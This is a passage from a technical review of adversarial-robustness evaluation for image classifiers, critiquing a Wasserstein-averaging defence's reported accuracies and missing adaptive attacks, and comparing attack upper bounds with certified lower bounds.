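| PGD (ℓ2) | 43.6 → 62.0% | 2.7 → 32.5% |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 16.4 → 31.8% | 0.0 → 14.6% |
| One gradient-sign step (ℓ∞) | 71.8 → 75.0% | 37.5 → 43.1% |
| AutoAttack | 9.1 → 28.1% | 0.0 → 10.2% |

The ℓ∞ limits were 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacks appear to have targeted the network without averaging, which was applied afterwards, so they are all transferred attacks.

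The pattern in the table arises because the attacks push images different distances past the decision boundary. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that causes an error, so their images lie just past the boundary, and almost any small change can return them to the correct class. PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as the limit allows, so its images end up deeper in the wrong class and averaging corrects few of them.

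The full defence misclassifies transferred attack images that are within the 8/255 limit, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that limit is at most 14.6%. If the transferred attacks had failed, they would have proved little. If AutoAttack used the same limit, the defence's robust accuracy is at most 10.2%, about what random guessing would achieve. Subramanyam and Raj concede that the method is weaker than adversarial training.

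Measured against the procedure above, the evaluation looks like this:

| Check | What Subramanyam and Raj did |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Reported: 99.0 → 98.9% on MNIST, 94.8 → 88.4% on CIFAR-10, 70.2 → 60.5% on CIFAR-100 |
| Different kinds of attack | Six, all apparently aimed at the bare network |
| Gradients through the averaging | None |
| Gradient-free attack on the full defence | None |
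| Steps, step sizes and restarts | Not given |
| Larger limits | Tried 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10; accuracies "low", without figures |
| Worst result for each image | Not reported |
| Wasserstein attack | None |

One of the missing checks would have shown that the paper's headline accuracies are inconsistent with its PGD results. The headline table gives 90.3% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.17 under an unnamed attack, but PGD leaves 31.8% at the smaller limit of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the headline accuracy is 53.8% at 0.17, while PGD leaves 14.6% at 8/255 (about 0.03). Accuracy cannot rise with the limit, so the headline figures must come from a much weaker attack and are not evidence of robustness.

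An adaptive attack looks straightforward. The averaging is deterministic and its steps are smooth formulas, so software could differentiate through them. If that proved slow or unstable, the identity function would be a natural substitute for the averaging when computing gradients, because the output is meant to resemble the input.

The formula suggests that the resemblance is very close. Take a digit made of 100 white pixels, each with a value of 0.01 after normalisation. If p equals the input, the last term is zero and the average transport cost is roughly 1, mostly from the shifted copy. The best p cannot give a higher total. With θ at 100,000, as in the experiments, p can then differ from the input by at most about 0.0045 in ℓ2, or 0.45 on the ordinary brightness scale. Swapping one white pixel with a black neighbour is a change of 1.41, so the exact solution could not undo even one such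 swap, and an attacker at radius 0.1 can make about ten. The number of iterations is not given, so the real algorithm may stop well short of the exact solution, and its output could differ more from the input.

The tests of this defence, which is built on Wasserstein averages, left out an obvious candidate, a Wasserstein attack. The defence was based on the hypothesis that attacks designed for ℓp limits might not work in Wasserstein space, which gives no reason to expect protection from attacks designed for that space. A quick first test would be to run the exact attack on the undefended network and then pass the attacked images through the averaging. The calculation above suggests that most of them would still fool the network.

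### When every attack fails

Since no finite number of failed attacks proves that a network is robust, a defender could reasonably ask what the whole procedure is for.

Passing these checks rules out many errors. Simple versions of them would have caught the problems with the 2019 training results, the thermometer encoding and the headline figures for the barycentre defence. Passing is also some evidence of robustness if the same attacks have broken similar networks. That evidence is stronger when more people have tried to break the defence, but Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing old defences for every ten that proposed new ones, and very few people have worked on Wasserstein attacks.

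Certificates give a guarantee that no later attack can overturn, provided that the proof is correct. Levine and Feizi's smoothing needs 11,000 runs of the network per image and loses some clean accuracy to certify very small radii. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only the images someone has checked. This is a mild limitation for new images from the same source, since a test set of 10,000 gives the certified share to within about one percentage point. It is more serious if the defence is used on images from a different source.

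The most informative report would give both a certified lower bound on a network's accuracy under attack and an upper bound from strong attacks on the same network. Nobody seems to have published both bounds for the Wasserstein ball. The networks trained on Frank-Wolfe have been tested against strong attacks but have no certificates. Smoothed networks do have certificates, but they have been tested only against the 2019 attack. Running the exact attack on a smoothed MNIST network, with gradients averaged over the noise, would provide the missing upper bound.
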